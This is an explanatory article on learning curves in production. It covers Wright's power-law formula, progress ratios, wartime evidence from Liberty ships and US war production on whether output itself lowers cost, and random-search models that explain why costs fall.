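# Learning curves, learning by doing and organizational forgetting in production

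## What a learning curve is and how it is calculated

In manufacturing, a learning curve shows how the labour or cost needed to make one unit of a product changes with the number of units the same firm or plant has already made. The curve usually slopes downward. For example, the tenth aircraft off a line takes fewer hours than the first, and the hundredth takes fewer than the tenth. Researchers have found the same pattern in shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors, and aircraft companies have long used it to forecast costs, plan their workforces and negotiate contracts. A firm whose output slows or stops can lose part of its production know-how, even when no individual worker has forgotten anything. Researchers call this loss organizational forgetting.

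### Wright's airframes

The classic account of the learning curve is "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes", a 1936 article by Theodore P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. Wright had begun studying the subject in 1922, and others were probably studying it too. According to *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012), the idea that organizations improve with experience had begun to figure in military procurement and scheduling at least ten years before Wright's article appeared.

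Wright plotted cost against the sequence number of the aeroplane. The line fell and gradually flattened, but it looked straight when he redrew it on logarithmic scales. He had little data by later standards. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences* that one sequence covered fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40, despite years of data gathering. Wright found that material and overhead costs fell too. He assumed that no major design change interrupted the run.

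His explanations were practical. Workers become more proficient, and fewer changes disconcert them. The time spent setting up machines and fixtures is spread over more aircraft. With more tooling and more standard procedures, the plant can also use less skilled workers. Mishina observes that these reasons match, almost point for point, the ones Adam Smith gave in 1776 for the productivity of a pin factory, when he was explaining the advantages of large-scale operations. Thompson counts three explanations in the article and considers only one of them unambiguously organizational learning. The others fit ordinary economies of scale just as well.

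Wright's result was only later named a "learning curve", and it has also been called a "progress function", an "improvement curve" and several other names. In *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, the US Air Force officer Colasuonno (1967) preferred "progress curve", arguing that nobody could say how much of the saving came from workers learning and how much from engineers and managers. "Learning curve" became the usual name, but it implies a cause that the plotted line cannot establish.

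### The formula

The standard formula is a power law:

hours for unit n = A × n^(−b)

Here A is the number of hours for the first unit, which sets the height of the curve, and the exponent b sets how steeply the curve falls. Taking logarithms gives log(hours) = log A − b × log n, the equation of a straight line. This is why Wright's plots were straight lines on logarithmic scales and why analysts can estimate A and b by ordinary regression.

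The useful property of a power law appears when output doubles. Divide the hours for unit 2n by the hours for unit n, and both A and n cancel:

progress ratio = 2^(−b)

The progress ratio is the share of unit hours that remains after cumulative output doubles. It is the same whether output goes from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. The learning rate is the share by which unit hours fall with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), and b equals −log(progress ratio) / log 2. An "80 percent curve" has a progress ratio of 80 percent, a learning rate of 20 percent and a b of about 0.322. The labels are easy to confuse because a higher progress ratio means slower learning.

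If the first aircraft on an 80 percent curve takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. Unit 100 falls between doublings, so its time comes from the formula, which gives 100,000 × 100^(−0.322), or about 22,700 hours. Most of the saving comes early. The second aircraft takes 20,000 fewer hours than the first, while the hundredth takes only about 5,700 fewer than the fiftieth.

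Small differences in slope compound. With the same 100,000-hour first unit:

| Progress ratio | Learning rate | b | Hours for unit 2 | Hours for unit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.152 | 90,000 | 49,700 |
| 85% | 15% | 0.234 | 85,000 | 34,000 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.322 | 80,000 | 22,700 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.515 | 70,000 | 9,400 |

A steep slope does not by itself show that a factory is good, because the slope is related to the starting level. Colasuonno describes a Boeing study that concluded that intense planning and tooling before production reduce the hours for the first unit and also flatten the curve, since less remains to improve. If one plant starts at 100,000 hours on an 80 percent curve and a better-prepared plant starts at 60,000 hours on an 85 percent curve, the second plant learns more slowly by the usual measure but needs fewer hours for each aircraft until about unit 340.

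### Unit hours and average hours

Two versions of the formula are in use, and they give different answers from the same numbers. In Wright's version, the *cumulative average*, which is the average hours per unit for all units made so far, falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. J. R. Crawford, working from aircraft data of the Second World War, applied the formula to the hours for each individual unit. Most of what follows uses Crawford's version.

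*Cumulative Average Formulation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, illustrates Wright's version with a 90 percent slope. If the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81.

If the same 80 percent curve describes the cumulative average, the first two aircraft average 80,000 hours, or 160,000 in total, so the second must have taken 60,000 hours rather than 80,000. By unit 100 the average is 22,700 hours, but the hundredth aircraft itself takes only about 15,400. All 100 aircraft take roughly 2.27 million hours under the cumulative-average form and 3.27 million under the unit form, so a buyer and a seller who agreed on "an 80 percent curve" without specifying the form could have estimates a million hours apart.

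A sudden jump in hours after a strike or a model change is also easier to see in unit data than in a cumulative average, which dilutes it with the hours for every earlier aircraft. Manufacturers have often recorded hours by lot (a batch of aircraft) instead of by single unit. The analyst must then choose a unit number to represent the lot, and the middle one is not quite right when hours are falling quickly.

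### How widely learning rates differ

The 80 percent figure comes from airframes, though writers have sometimes treated it as nearly universal. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, linked it to the mix of assembly and machine work. About three-quarters of the direct labour in an airframe was assembly, where people set the pace. He put the slope at about 85 percent for an even split between assembly and machine work, and at about 90 percent when three-quarters was machine work. He also found a slope of around 90 percent for a catalytic cracking unit in an oil refinery, a heavily automated plant where one might expect no learning, when he plotted the days it took to process 100,000 barrels. Colasuonno reports that the economist Werner Hirsch had earlier found a similar gap between departments, with slopes averaging 87.1 percent in machining and 75.4 percent in assembly.

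The type of work explains only part of the spread. In a sample of more than 100 studies that John Dutton and Annie Thomas assembled in 1984, progress ratios ran from 55 to 108 percent, according to Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*. A ratio of 108 percent means that costs rose by 8 percent with each doubling. If the first unit took 100,000 hours, the hundredth would take about 1,900 hours at the lowest ratio and about 167,000 at the highest. Rates also vary between firms in one industry and between units of one firm. In a 1990 review, Argote and Epple found that some organizations made remarkable gains while others learned little or nothing. The reasons they listed included employee turnover, knowledge transferred from other products and firms, economies of scale, and forgetting. The basic formula leaves out forgetting because it counts an aircraft built five years ago as heavily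 as one built last week.

*Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production* (Alchian, 1963) used wartime airframe records to test how accurately learning curves fitted to past production predict the labour needed for a new programme. Alchian had finished the paper by 1949, but its reliance on classified data delayed publication. According to Colasuonno's summary, a curve for the whole industry, or for a general type such as bombers, mispredicted the labour for the first 1,000 aircraft by about 25 percent on average. Fitting the curve to the manufacturer's own past production reduced the error only to 22 percent. That is accurate enough for a rough budget, but not for setting a contract price when a few percent matters.

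The line may not be straight, either. The main argument in Asher's (1956) RAND Corporation study, *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, is arithmetical. If departments learn at different rates, their combined hours cannot follow a single power law, because the slower-learning departments make up a growing share of the remaining hours. With Hirsch's two averages, a product that starts as three-quarters assembly and one-quarter machining by hours would retain about 78 percent of its total hours after the first doubling. By about unit 1,000, machining would account for more than half of the remaining hours, and each doubling would leave about 82 percent.

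That bend is gentle and would be hard to see over a few hundred units. Asher's data for fighter aircraft looked like a straight line up to about unit 300. The bend matters more over longer runs. According to Colasuonno, Asher found that extending a straight line from unit 100 to unit 1,000 could produce an error of more than 25 percent. Alchian saw no sign in his data that the decline stopped, though he added that a much larger output might show otherwise. Nicholas Baloff found that in 20 of 28 cases from machine-intensive manufacturing, steady improvement during a start-up phase changed abruptly to a plateau.

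### Learning, scale, time and capital

Several things besides experience usually change while a plant accumulates output, and each can produce a line similar to a learning curve. Even a perfect fit therefore does not show that experience lowered the hours.

Economies of scale are savings from making more per month or building a bigger plant, and in principle they need no experience. A plant that doubled its rate would get them at once and lose them when the rate fell. Savings from learning depend on how much the plant has already made, and would survive a fall in the rate, at least until the know-how decayed. The two kinds of savings can be nearly the same size. Hirschmann cites a rule of thumb for process plants that doubling capacity multiplies construction cost by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. Construction cost per barrel of capacity then falls by 19 percent without any learning, which is almost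 the same as the 20 percent fall that an 80 percent learning curve gives for each doubling of cumulative output.

Analysts can try to separate the effect of cumulative output from that of the production rate r by adding r to the formula, as hours = A × n^(−b) × r^(−c). But cumulative output is the sum of the monthly rates, so in a growing programme both rise together and a regression has little information to separate their effects. Alchian's paper grew out of a mistake that weapons planners nearly made in 1948, which was to relate cost to the rate of output and ignore the number of items produced.

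Boeing's B-17 bomber, which Mishina studied at the company's Seattle plant, shows how hard it is to separate the variables. Deliveries of the main production version rose from 5 in September 1941 to 362 in March 1944. Direct labour fell from 142,837 hours per airframe in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. Regressing hours on cumulative output gives b = 0.472, a fall of 27.9 percent per doubling, and the equation accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in the logarithm of hours. But its errors in successive months were correlated, which suggests that the equation left something out. And as Boeing cut back production, hours climbed to 21,357 by December 1944. The formula cannot produce a rise, because cumulative output never falls. The rise could be due to lower volume or to the disruption of winding down a line, which Hirschmann describes as a common cause of upturns at the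 end of a contract.

Costs may also fall because of the passage of time rather than cumulative output. Engineers can improve a process even when the line isn't running, and methods and materials developed elsewhere improve as well. If output grows steadily, the effects of time and experience can't be distinguished. For example, if cumulative output doubles every two years on an 80 percent curve, unit hours fall by about 10.6 percent a year, and a calendar trend fits the data equally well. The management consultancy BCG (the Boston Consulting Group) also noted that each year has roughly the same percentage effect on cost when accumulated units grow at a constant percentage rate. Only a change in the growth rate can separate the two effects, which is one reason wartime surges and shutdowns are valuable evidence in the dispute over whether output itself lowers cost.

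Cumulative output may not be the best measure of experience. Mishina proposed using the highest output a plant has reached so far, reasoning that people learn most when they have to solve the problems of producing at a rate they have never run at before. Lapré knows of only two studies that compared this measure with cumulative output and calendar time, one on bombers and one on tire cord, and it performed best in both. However, two plants are limited evidence, and peak output is close to being a measure of scale.

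Finally, added capital can reduce labour hours much more than it reduces cost. Colasuonno describes a case from the analyst G. W. Carr in which two competing manufacturers had almost identical overall costs. One spent little on tools and used many hours of expensive labour, while the other spent heavily on tooling and used about 20 percent less labour. The second looks far more efficient if judged by hours alone. A falling labour curve may therefore reflect the purchase of machines as much as learning.

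### From labour hours to total cost

Measuring in hours avoids distortions from inflation and overhead accounting. But business strategists care about total cost, so in the 1960s BCG extended the relation to total cost and called it the "experience curve". As Thompson recounts, BCG's founder Bruce Henderson claimed in 1968 that *all* costs fell by around 20 to 30 percent with each doubling of accumulated production, without limit. BCG reasoned that competitors with stable market shares and similar histories would see their costs fall in parallel, and that a shift in market position would change their relative costs. Analysts now often apply the same relation to an entire industry and call it Wright's law.

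This went well beyond what the airframe studies had shown. Asher had found that material costs fell much more slowly than labour costs, so that materials grew from 10 percent of production cost at the first unit to almost 40 percent at the thousandth. A total-cost curve should therefore be flatter than the labour curve, and should flatten further as production continues. Dutton, Thomas and Butler's *The History of Progress Functions as a Managerial Technology* found that applied researchers had often ignored the contingencies that the leading theoretical studies stressed.

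BCG's *The Experience Curve* concedes that the causes of the effect are imperfectly understood, that capital replaces labour along the curve, and that costs do not decline as expected when a company restricts investment. Yet it also treats the absence of the effect as almost a warning of mismanagement or misunderstanding. This makes the claim very hard to refute, because a company whose costs do not fall can be dismissed as badly run.

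Some industries fit the pattern very well. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives the example of solar panels, whose price fell by 20 percent with each doubling of the world's cumulative capacity, from $106 to $0.38 per watt over about four decades. However, price includes profit margins as well as cost, and a worldwide total mixes the experience of many firms with the effects of research and larger factories. According to the same source, most technologies do not follow Wright's law. The prices of bicycles, refrigerators and coal power plants, for example, have not fallen in this way as production accumulated.

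## Whether output itself lowers cost: Liberty ships and wartime production

A learning curve that fits the data well, like the one for solar panels, does not show whether making more units lowered the cost. This matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for early production. If output lowers cost, a government can make a new technology cheaper by buying it while it is still expensive, but if the cost would fall anyway, the government can wait and pay less.

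### Learning curves without learning

Suppose the cost of a product falls for an outside reason, such as cheaper materials or better machine tools. The maker can then cut its price, sell more and accumulate output faster. Cost falls as cumulative output rises, but the fall in cost caused the rise in output.

The economist William Nordhaus built a simple model of this problem, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use to introduce their own work. In the model, unit cost depends on cumulative output Z and on time t:

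cost = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

Here b is the true learning exponent and a is the rate at which cost falls whether or not anyone produces anything. Demand grows at a rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and it also rises by ε percent for each 1 percent fall in price. If price equals cost and output grows exponentially, an analyst who plots cost against cumulative output does not recover b. The slope is instead

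measured exponent = (a + bd) / (aε + d)

Suppose experience has no effect on cost, so b is zero. Outside improvements cut cost by 5 percent a year, demand grows by 10 percent a year on its own, and ε is 1. Output then grows by 15 percent a year, and the measured exponent is 0.05 / 0.15, or 0.33, which gives a progress ratio of 79 percent. The analyst would find almost exactly Wright's airframe curve, even though none of the fall in cost came from production experience.

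Lafond and colleagues report that Thompson reached a similar result by simulation in 2012. In his model, cost depended only on time and on random disturbances that persisted from one period to the next, and demand responded to price. Ordinary learning-curve regressions still showed an effect of experience.

Removing the effect of price on demand would not solve the problem. Setting ε to zero in the example above raises the measured exponent to 0.5, which is further from the true value. The remaining error arises because output grows steadily, so the effect of experience can't be distinguished from the effect of time. Suppose a plant's cumulative output doubles every year while its hours per unit fall by 20 percent a year. One analyst attributes the whole fall to experience, another to time, and a third half to each. In year 5 the plant slows down, and its cumulative output grows by only 25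 percent.

| Year | Cumulative output | Hours if only experience matters | Hours if both matter equally | Hours if only time matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 3 | 400 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| 4 | 800 | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 477 | 442 | 410 |

Only the slowdown in year 5 distinguishes the analysts' explanations. Actual output also fluctuates from year to year, but cumulative output is a running total, which smooths out most of the fluctuation.

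A regression can include a time trend alongside experience to separate their effects, but the estimates become unstable when the two move together. Nordhaus found that adding a trend changed the experience coefficient for some products by more than a factor of ten. In a study of renewable energy technologies, also cited by Lafond and colleagues, adding a trend sharply reduced the estimated effect of experience. An analyst therefore needs an industry in which demand did not depend on price and output did not grow smoothly. Wartime production comes closer to this than most peacetime industries.

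### The Liberty ships

In 1941 the US Maritime Commission began a huge expansion of the merchant fleet under its Emergency Shipbuilding Program. Most of the new vessels were Liberty ships, welded cargo ships with a displacement of 7,000 tons. According to Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), 16 yards delivered 2,580 standard ships over four years, by far the longest production run of a single ship design. Another 119 tankers, colliers and transports counted as Liberty ships, for a total of 2,699.

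The yards worked somewhat like assembly lines. Steel entered on the inland side and passed through a prefabrication area, where workers welded it into large sections of the ship. Cranes then lifted the sections onto one of the ways, the berths where hulls are built before launching. Prefabrication freed the ways sooner, and it saved labour because workers could hold plates at angles that suited automatic welding or made hand welding easier. Each ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welders supplied about a third of the direct labour.

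The savings at the four largest yards were striking:

| Yard | Liberty ships | Hours, first ship | Hours, best ship | Hours, last ship | Days, first ship | Days, last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 336 | 1,735,000 | 406,000 | 475,000 | 273 | 48 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 351 | 1,164,000 | 302,000 | 352,000 | 159 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 284 | 1,199,000 | 412,000 | 465,000 | 244 | 40 |
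| Oregon | 330 | 1,058,000 | 294,000 | 530,000 | 253 | 25 |

Richmond also built one ship in seven days, but as a publicity stunt. Its next fastest took 25.

At all four yards, the last ship took more hours to build than the best one. Some luck always goes into a best result, but at Oregon the gap was 80 percent. Cumulative output cannot explain a rise in hours, here or for the B-17 at Boeing's Seattle plant.

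A. D. Searle published the first analysis of these gains in 1945. Output per worker across the programme had risen by about 40 percent a year for three years. Searle found that labour hours per ship at individual yards fell by 12 to 24 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. The rates varied more between yards than between vessel types within a yard, which suggests that management mattered.

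In a 1965 study, Leonard Rapping attributed the gains to learning by doing, meaning improvement that comes from production itself, and this became the usual interpretation. He pooled data from 15 yards and estimated how monthly output depended on labour hours, the number of ways in use and the yard's cumulative output. The exponent on cumulative output averaged 0.23 across his six regressions, so a yard that had doubled its cumulative output could produce about 17 percent more with the same labour and ways. The effect remained when he added calendar time, which had no significant influence of its own.

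This result looked strong because the ship design was standard and the wartime government did not order more ships in response to falling costs. In 1993 the economist Robert Lucas called it "the best evidence I know of" on productivity change on the job and praised the cleanness of the experiment. Rapping himself had urged extreme caution in interpreting his regressions, but later writers rarely repeated the warning.

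### New machinery at the yards

Rapping had no data on equipment, so he measured a yard's capital by its number of shipbuilding ways, which hardly changed at any one yard. He therefore in effect assumed that each yard had much the same equipment throughout the war, and his estimate of the effect of experience included any gains from new cranes, welding machines and prefabrication buildings.

Thompson looked for the missing records in the US National Archives. His main case was the California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship) in Los Angeles, for which he found the labour hours spent on each ship. These figures came from audited accounts, since each yard had to invoice the Maritime Commission every 15 days for its spending on each ship.

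The Commission approved $9.1 million for Calship in January and April 1941 to build ways and supporting facilities, only a third of the eventual investment. In January 1942, after the yard had laid 19 keels, the Commission approved another $2.8 million for prefabrication buildings and electrical and automatic welding facilities. In June 1942, after 50 keels, it approved $1.9 million for more welding equipment and new cranes that could lift larger sections. Other approvals up to January 1943 added $8.2 million. A final $4.7 million in April 1943 went mainly towards converting the yard to build the heavier Victory ship.

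Calship's capital thus grew along with its output, and Thompson found that cumulative output tracked the capital stock very closely.

The investment could itself have been a result of learning, since managers who have built 50 ships know where the bottlenecks are and which crane would relieve them. Thompson answers that every major addition followed an unexpected increase in orders. Calship won a contract for 109 more ships on 16 January 1942, just after the United States entered the war, and the Commission approved the $2.8 million on the same day. This is good evidence that experience did not trigger the spending, but weaker evidence that it did not influence what the yard chose to buy. Some know-how probably reached the yards as equipment. Thompson quotes the Commission's vice-chairman, Vice Admiral Vickery, who told Congress that additional spending often came from "everybody thinking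 of something new they wanted". According to a historian of the programme, Vickery also went from yard to yard telling each what the others did better.

A comparison between yards also suggests that capital mattered, though less strongly. Thompson compared four yards of above-average productivity with three below average. The more productive yards had about 41 tons of crane capacity per way, compared with 27 at the others, and about 60 percent more prefabrication space. However, Bethlehem-Fairfield was in the less productive group even though it had the most expensive machinery per way of the seven. As Thompson notes, differences between yards do not by themselves explain why a single yard improved over time.

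Calship's improvement also looks much smaller when measured by cost instead of hours. Hours per ship fell by 73 percent between the yard's first Liberty and its last, but the cost to the Maritime Commission fell by only 29 percent, from $3.8 million to $2.7 million. Based on those two ships alone, each doubling of cumulative output reduced hours by about 14 percent and cost by about 4 percent. Neither figure allows for changes in wages and prices over the war.

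### Speed and cracked hulls

Thompson also shows that later Liberty ships were often not as good as the first, although the learning interpretation assumed that quality stayed constant. More than a tenth of the fleet developed fractures, and some of the failures were disastrous. He blames poor supervision and defective welding, which incentive payments for fast work encouraged. Welders supplied a third of the direct labour, so hurrying their work could cut many hours from a ship's total.

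He used Coast Guard records to match fractures with individual ships, and found that labour productivity was an excellent predictor of whether a ship would crack. Ships built with fewer hours of labour were more likely to fracture, yet on an ordinary learning curve the reduction in hours appears as improvement.

The link between speed and fractures undermines the assumption that the product stayed constant, which was a large part of why the Liberty ships were attractive as an experiment. It does not show how many hours the bad welding saved, however. Ships that took few hours also tended to be built later in the programme, when much else about the yards had changed.

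### Yards that were still under construction

Calship laid its first keel in May 1941, little more than four months after work on the yard began. Other yards also started building ships before finishing their facilities, often with methods very different from the mass production that followed. Thompson estimates that low labour productivity on roughly the first dozen ships accounts for perhaps half of the wartime growth in productivity.

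A learning curve also produces much of its saving early, so the early concentration of savings at Calship is not evidence against learning. If one draws a smooth power law through the yard's first and last Liberty ships, more than half of the hours saved between them come within the first 12 ships. The evidence against learning is that the slow start has another known cause, the unfinished prefabrication area. Without it, workers would have needed many more hours than later crews, however experienced they were.

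Thompson then divided Calship's productivity growth among its sources. More capital accounted for a large majority of it, and changes in capacity utilization, ship quality and workforce size accounted for most of the rest. In the 1997 working paper he concluded that learning by doing explained almost none of the growth. Adjusting for these other influences would shrink the fall of about 14 percent per doubling to nearly zero.

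That conclusion was probably too strong, and he claimed less in his 2001 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Lafond and colleagues summarize the article as finding that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning by doing and that higher capital explained most of the improvement in labour productivity. This leaves room for some learning, which the working paper had almost ruled out. But if cumulative output and capital moved together closely enough, even better records from the same yard could not separate their effects. Rapping could have credited experience with gains that came from capital, and a later analyst could make the opposite mistake.

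### Wartime demand as a natural experiment

Lafond and colleagues assembled records for a large part of American war production, rather than accounting for one yard in detail. They asked how much of the fall in cost was associated with a product's own cumulative output and how much with time.

Their case rests on how the US government bought weapons. In 1940 its 12 criteria for placing contracts included price. In March 1942 the War Production Board replaced them with three: speed of delivery, keeping the best facilities for the most difficult items, and choosing firms that needed the least additional machinery. Demand therefore depended much more on the needs of the war than on the cost of the goods. It also rose, levelled off and fell, so cumulative output did not simply rise steadily with time. Monthly output, cumulative output and time were still only partly separate, with correlations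 of roughly 50 to 90 percent, but in a comparable study of the chemical industry the correlations were all above 90 percent.

Price could still affect wartime orders. The military could favour the cheaper of two similar aircraft, and an efficient supplier could hope for repeat orders. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but argue that the government had little freedom to choose suppliers by cost when most were already working near full capacity.

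One of their examples is the M-20 armoured car, which Ford began to make in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September, dropped sharply by the following spring and never regained its peak, but hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. If hours depended on economies of scale, they would have risen when output fell, so this case favours experience or time as the explanation. At the B-17 plant Mishina studied, by contrast, hours rose as Boeing cut production. Lafond and colleagues say that Mishina's rejection of cumulative output does not generalize to their wider data.

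They used three sets of records. The first contains 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, of which 124 are for aircraft, 23 for Ford products, mostly vehicles, and 5 for ships. The second gives total unit cost for 523 military products, but at only two dates each, one early and one late in the war. Diana Greenwald found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives. The third contains monthly indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department. They dropped the Quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing and whose prices rose.

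They mainly regressed the *change* in the logarithm of cost on the change in the logarithm of cumulative output, with a constant. In effect, this compares periods or products in which experience grew quickly with those in which it grew slowly. The constant is the time trend, which captures any fall in cost that the regression would predict without growth in experience. The learning rates below follow from their estimated exponents of 0.217, 0.055 and 0.106.

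| Records | Average fall per month | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Total unit cost | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Taking the three together, Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version, keeps that conclusion. Monthly output had almost no effect once the regressions included experience and time, so the researchers found no convincing sign of economies of scale.

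This is stronger evidence than the Liberty ships alone that output itself lowers cost, because it covers hundreds of products and deals directly with both reverse causation and the time trend. But the equal split describes how much each factor contributed while wartime output was expanding very fast. In the labour records, cumulative output grew by about 20 percent a month, partly because Lafond and colleagues did not add an estimate of pre-war production to those series. If it had grown by only 5 percent a month with the same coefficients, experience would have explained a third of the fall in hours instead of two-thirds. The learning rates for total cost and contract prices are also far below the traditional 20 percent. Experience can still account for half of a cost decline when each doubling of output saves only a few percent, if output doubles often enough.

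The time trend is also an imperfect measure of outside technical progress. In the labour records it is a fall of 2.2 percent a month, or about 23 percent a year, and technology in general is unlikely to have improved that fast. The trend probably includes the effects of new machinery, newly completed factories and research, all of which increased during the war. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research data for individual products. They also assume that the best amounts of labour and capital grow at the same rate, which they admit may not suit a period of such heavy investment. Their results could therefore count equipment bought to meet a rush of orders as an effect of either time or experience, depending on when it arrived. Thompson's main objection still applies to the labour records, where one would expect machinery to have the largest effect.

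The estimates for labour hours hold up under most of the checks, but the effect of experience on contract prices disappears when each branch has its own time trend. With only seven series, though, that estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original figure. Changing the assumptions about pre-war output often increases the share of the savings attributed to time, but Lafond and colleagues could not raise it above about 70 percent without implausible assumptions. Letting older experience lose value, as it would if firms forget, also attributes somewhat more to time without changing the broad result. The effect of experience varied widely between products, and for some it was small. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki also finds that government purchases raised productivity, mainly in plants under capacity pressure.

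### When quality rises instead

War production mostly used fixed designs, which makes its unit costs easier to compare but less representative of ordinary industry. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Giovanni Dosi, Marco Grazzi and Nanditha Mathew that tracked unit costs at Indian firms without adjusting for quality. In research-intensive industries, unit costs tended to rise as output accumulated (a negative learning rate). A likely reason is that research went into better products, which cost more to make.

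The bias ran the other way at the Liberty yards, where worse welding made ships look cheaper to build than they would have been at constant quality, and so made the learning curve look too steep. At the Indian firms, better products may have hidden real gains in production. The Indian results thus count against a universal fall in unit cost, but they do not show that the firms failed to learn. Settling that would require tracking the cost of making the same product over time, and firms have little reason to keep a product unchanged for the sake of measurement.

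### What the critics accept

In his 2012 review, Thompson calls the pattern Wright found, that unit cost falls as cumulative output rises, one of the best-documented regularities in economics. But he objects to treating it as proof that organizations learn from accumulated output, and to basing business strategy on that reading without more direct evidence. In Lafond and colleagues' results, "experience" stands for anything that grows with a product's own output, which could include research as well as the skill of workers and managers. They conclude that a large increase in demand is likely to make costs fall faster, but they don't claim to know how.

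These positions are compatible, but they suit different decisions. A government that wants cheaper ships may not care whether the saving comes from practised welders or from the larger cranes that a big order justifies, as long as it counts the cost of the cranes. The source of the saving should matter a good deal to a firm that sells at a loss to build up volume. The early losses may give it a lasting advantage if its costs fall because its people have learned things that rivals do not know, but a rival with enough money can match savings from better machines by buying the same ones.

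## Why costs fall with repeated attempts

The wartime records suggest that output itself lowers cost, but Lafond and colleagues did not claim to know how. Several mathematical models show how this could happen without anyone becoming more skilled. In these models, people in a plant repeatedly try changes and keep those that work, and production gives them chances to try.

### Random search

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explained the learning curve as the result of random search among a fixed set of possible methods. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he was thinking of shop personnel who look for better techniques as they work. Each attempt draws one method at random, and the plant adopts it only if it is cheaper than the current one. The cost after n attempts is therefore the lowest of n random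 draws.

How fast that cost falls depends on how rare cheap methods are. Let cost run from 0 to 1, and suppose that the chance of drawing a method cheaper than x is x^k. If k is 1, all costs are equally likely. If k is 3, one draw in 8 costs less than 0.5, and only one in 1,000 costs less than 0.1. After n attempts, the best method so far usually lies near the cost that one draw in n would beat. Setting n × x^k equal to 1 gives

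expected cost ∝ n^(−1/k)

The exact average also contains a constant, which does not affect the slope. With k = 3, making ten times as many attempts reduces cost to 10^(−1/3), or about 46 percent, of its earlier level. Doubling the number of attempts reduces it to 79 percent, almost the same as on Wright's airframe curve.

The curve is a power law because each success cuts the cost by the same percentage on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls. With k = 3, a successful attempt finds a method that is on average a quarter cheaper than the one it replaces, whatever the current cost. At a cost of 0.5, one attempt in 8 succeeds, but at 0.25 only one in 64 does. The thousandth attempt is as random as the first, and more likely to fail because it has to beat a better method.

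Muth noted that the theory also fits some departures from a straight line. Improvement is irregular, and it is slower at first than under the power law it later follows. With k = 1, for example, going from one attempt to two cuts cost to 67 percent of its earlier level, while in the long run each doubling cuts it to 50 percent. Cost reduction also stops eventually if even the best method costs something. Suppose a product costs 100 dollars, 20 of which are unavoidable, and k is 3. A thousandfold increase in attempts reduces the other 80 dollars to 8, and another thousandfold increase saves only about 7 more.

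None of this is a strong test, because k can take whatever value fits the data. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast costs best. That result supports the power law, but not any particular explanation of it.

The number of successes, meaning new records, is a better test because it does not depend on k. If every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, the nth attempt has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far, so we should expect about 5 records in the first 100 attempts and 7 or 8 in the first 1,000. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, counted records in 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks, including superconducting materials, data science competitions and Formula 1 racing. Records came more often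 than random search would be expected to produce, but less often than if each attempt had a constant chance of success. They also came in bursts, and a long wait since the last record usually meant a long wait for the next.

Purely random search from a fixed set therefore looks wrong, at least in those fields. Yin and Wang reproduced the patterns by letting some attempts start afresh while others refined one component of the best existing design. They did not study factories, and they counted records rather than measuring how fast unit costs fell, so their result does not improve estimates of a learning curve's slope.

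### Parts that have to change together

Most products have many parts, and a change to one often forces changes to others. If a factory replaces a forklift with a conveyor belt, the next workstation may have to receive boxes at a different height. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) modeled this problem in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* by simplifying earlier work by Auerswald and others.

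Their model needs a map of which parts affect which, known to engineers as a design structure matrix. It has a row and a column for each part, with a mark wherever a change to one part affects the cost of another. Each attempt then has four steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Use the matrix to find every part that a change to it affects, including the part itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for each part in this cluster.
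4. Keep all the new costs if their total is lower than the cluster's old total, and otherwise reject them all.

In the simplest version every cluster contains the same number of parts, d. An attempt succeeds only if the new costs are low *together*, which is much less likely than a single low draw. As the product gets cheaper, the chance of success falls in proportion to cost raised to the power k × d, instead of k, and McNerney and colleagues show that in the long run

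cost ∝ attempts^(−1/(k × d))

| k × d | Progress ratio | Cost left after 10 times the attempts | Increase in attempts needed to halve cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 2 times |
| 2 | 71% | 32% | 4 times |
| 3 | 79% | 46% | 8 times |
| 5 | 87% | 63% | 32 times |
| 10 | 93% | 79% | 1,024 times |

The total number of parts does not affect the long-run slope. If the clusters are the same size, a product with 30 parts has a longer slow start than one with 10 but eventually improves as steeply.

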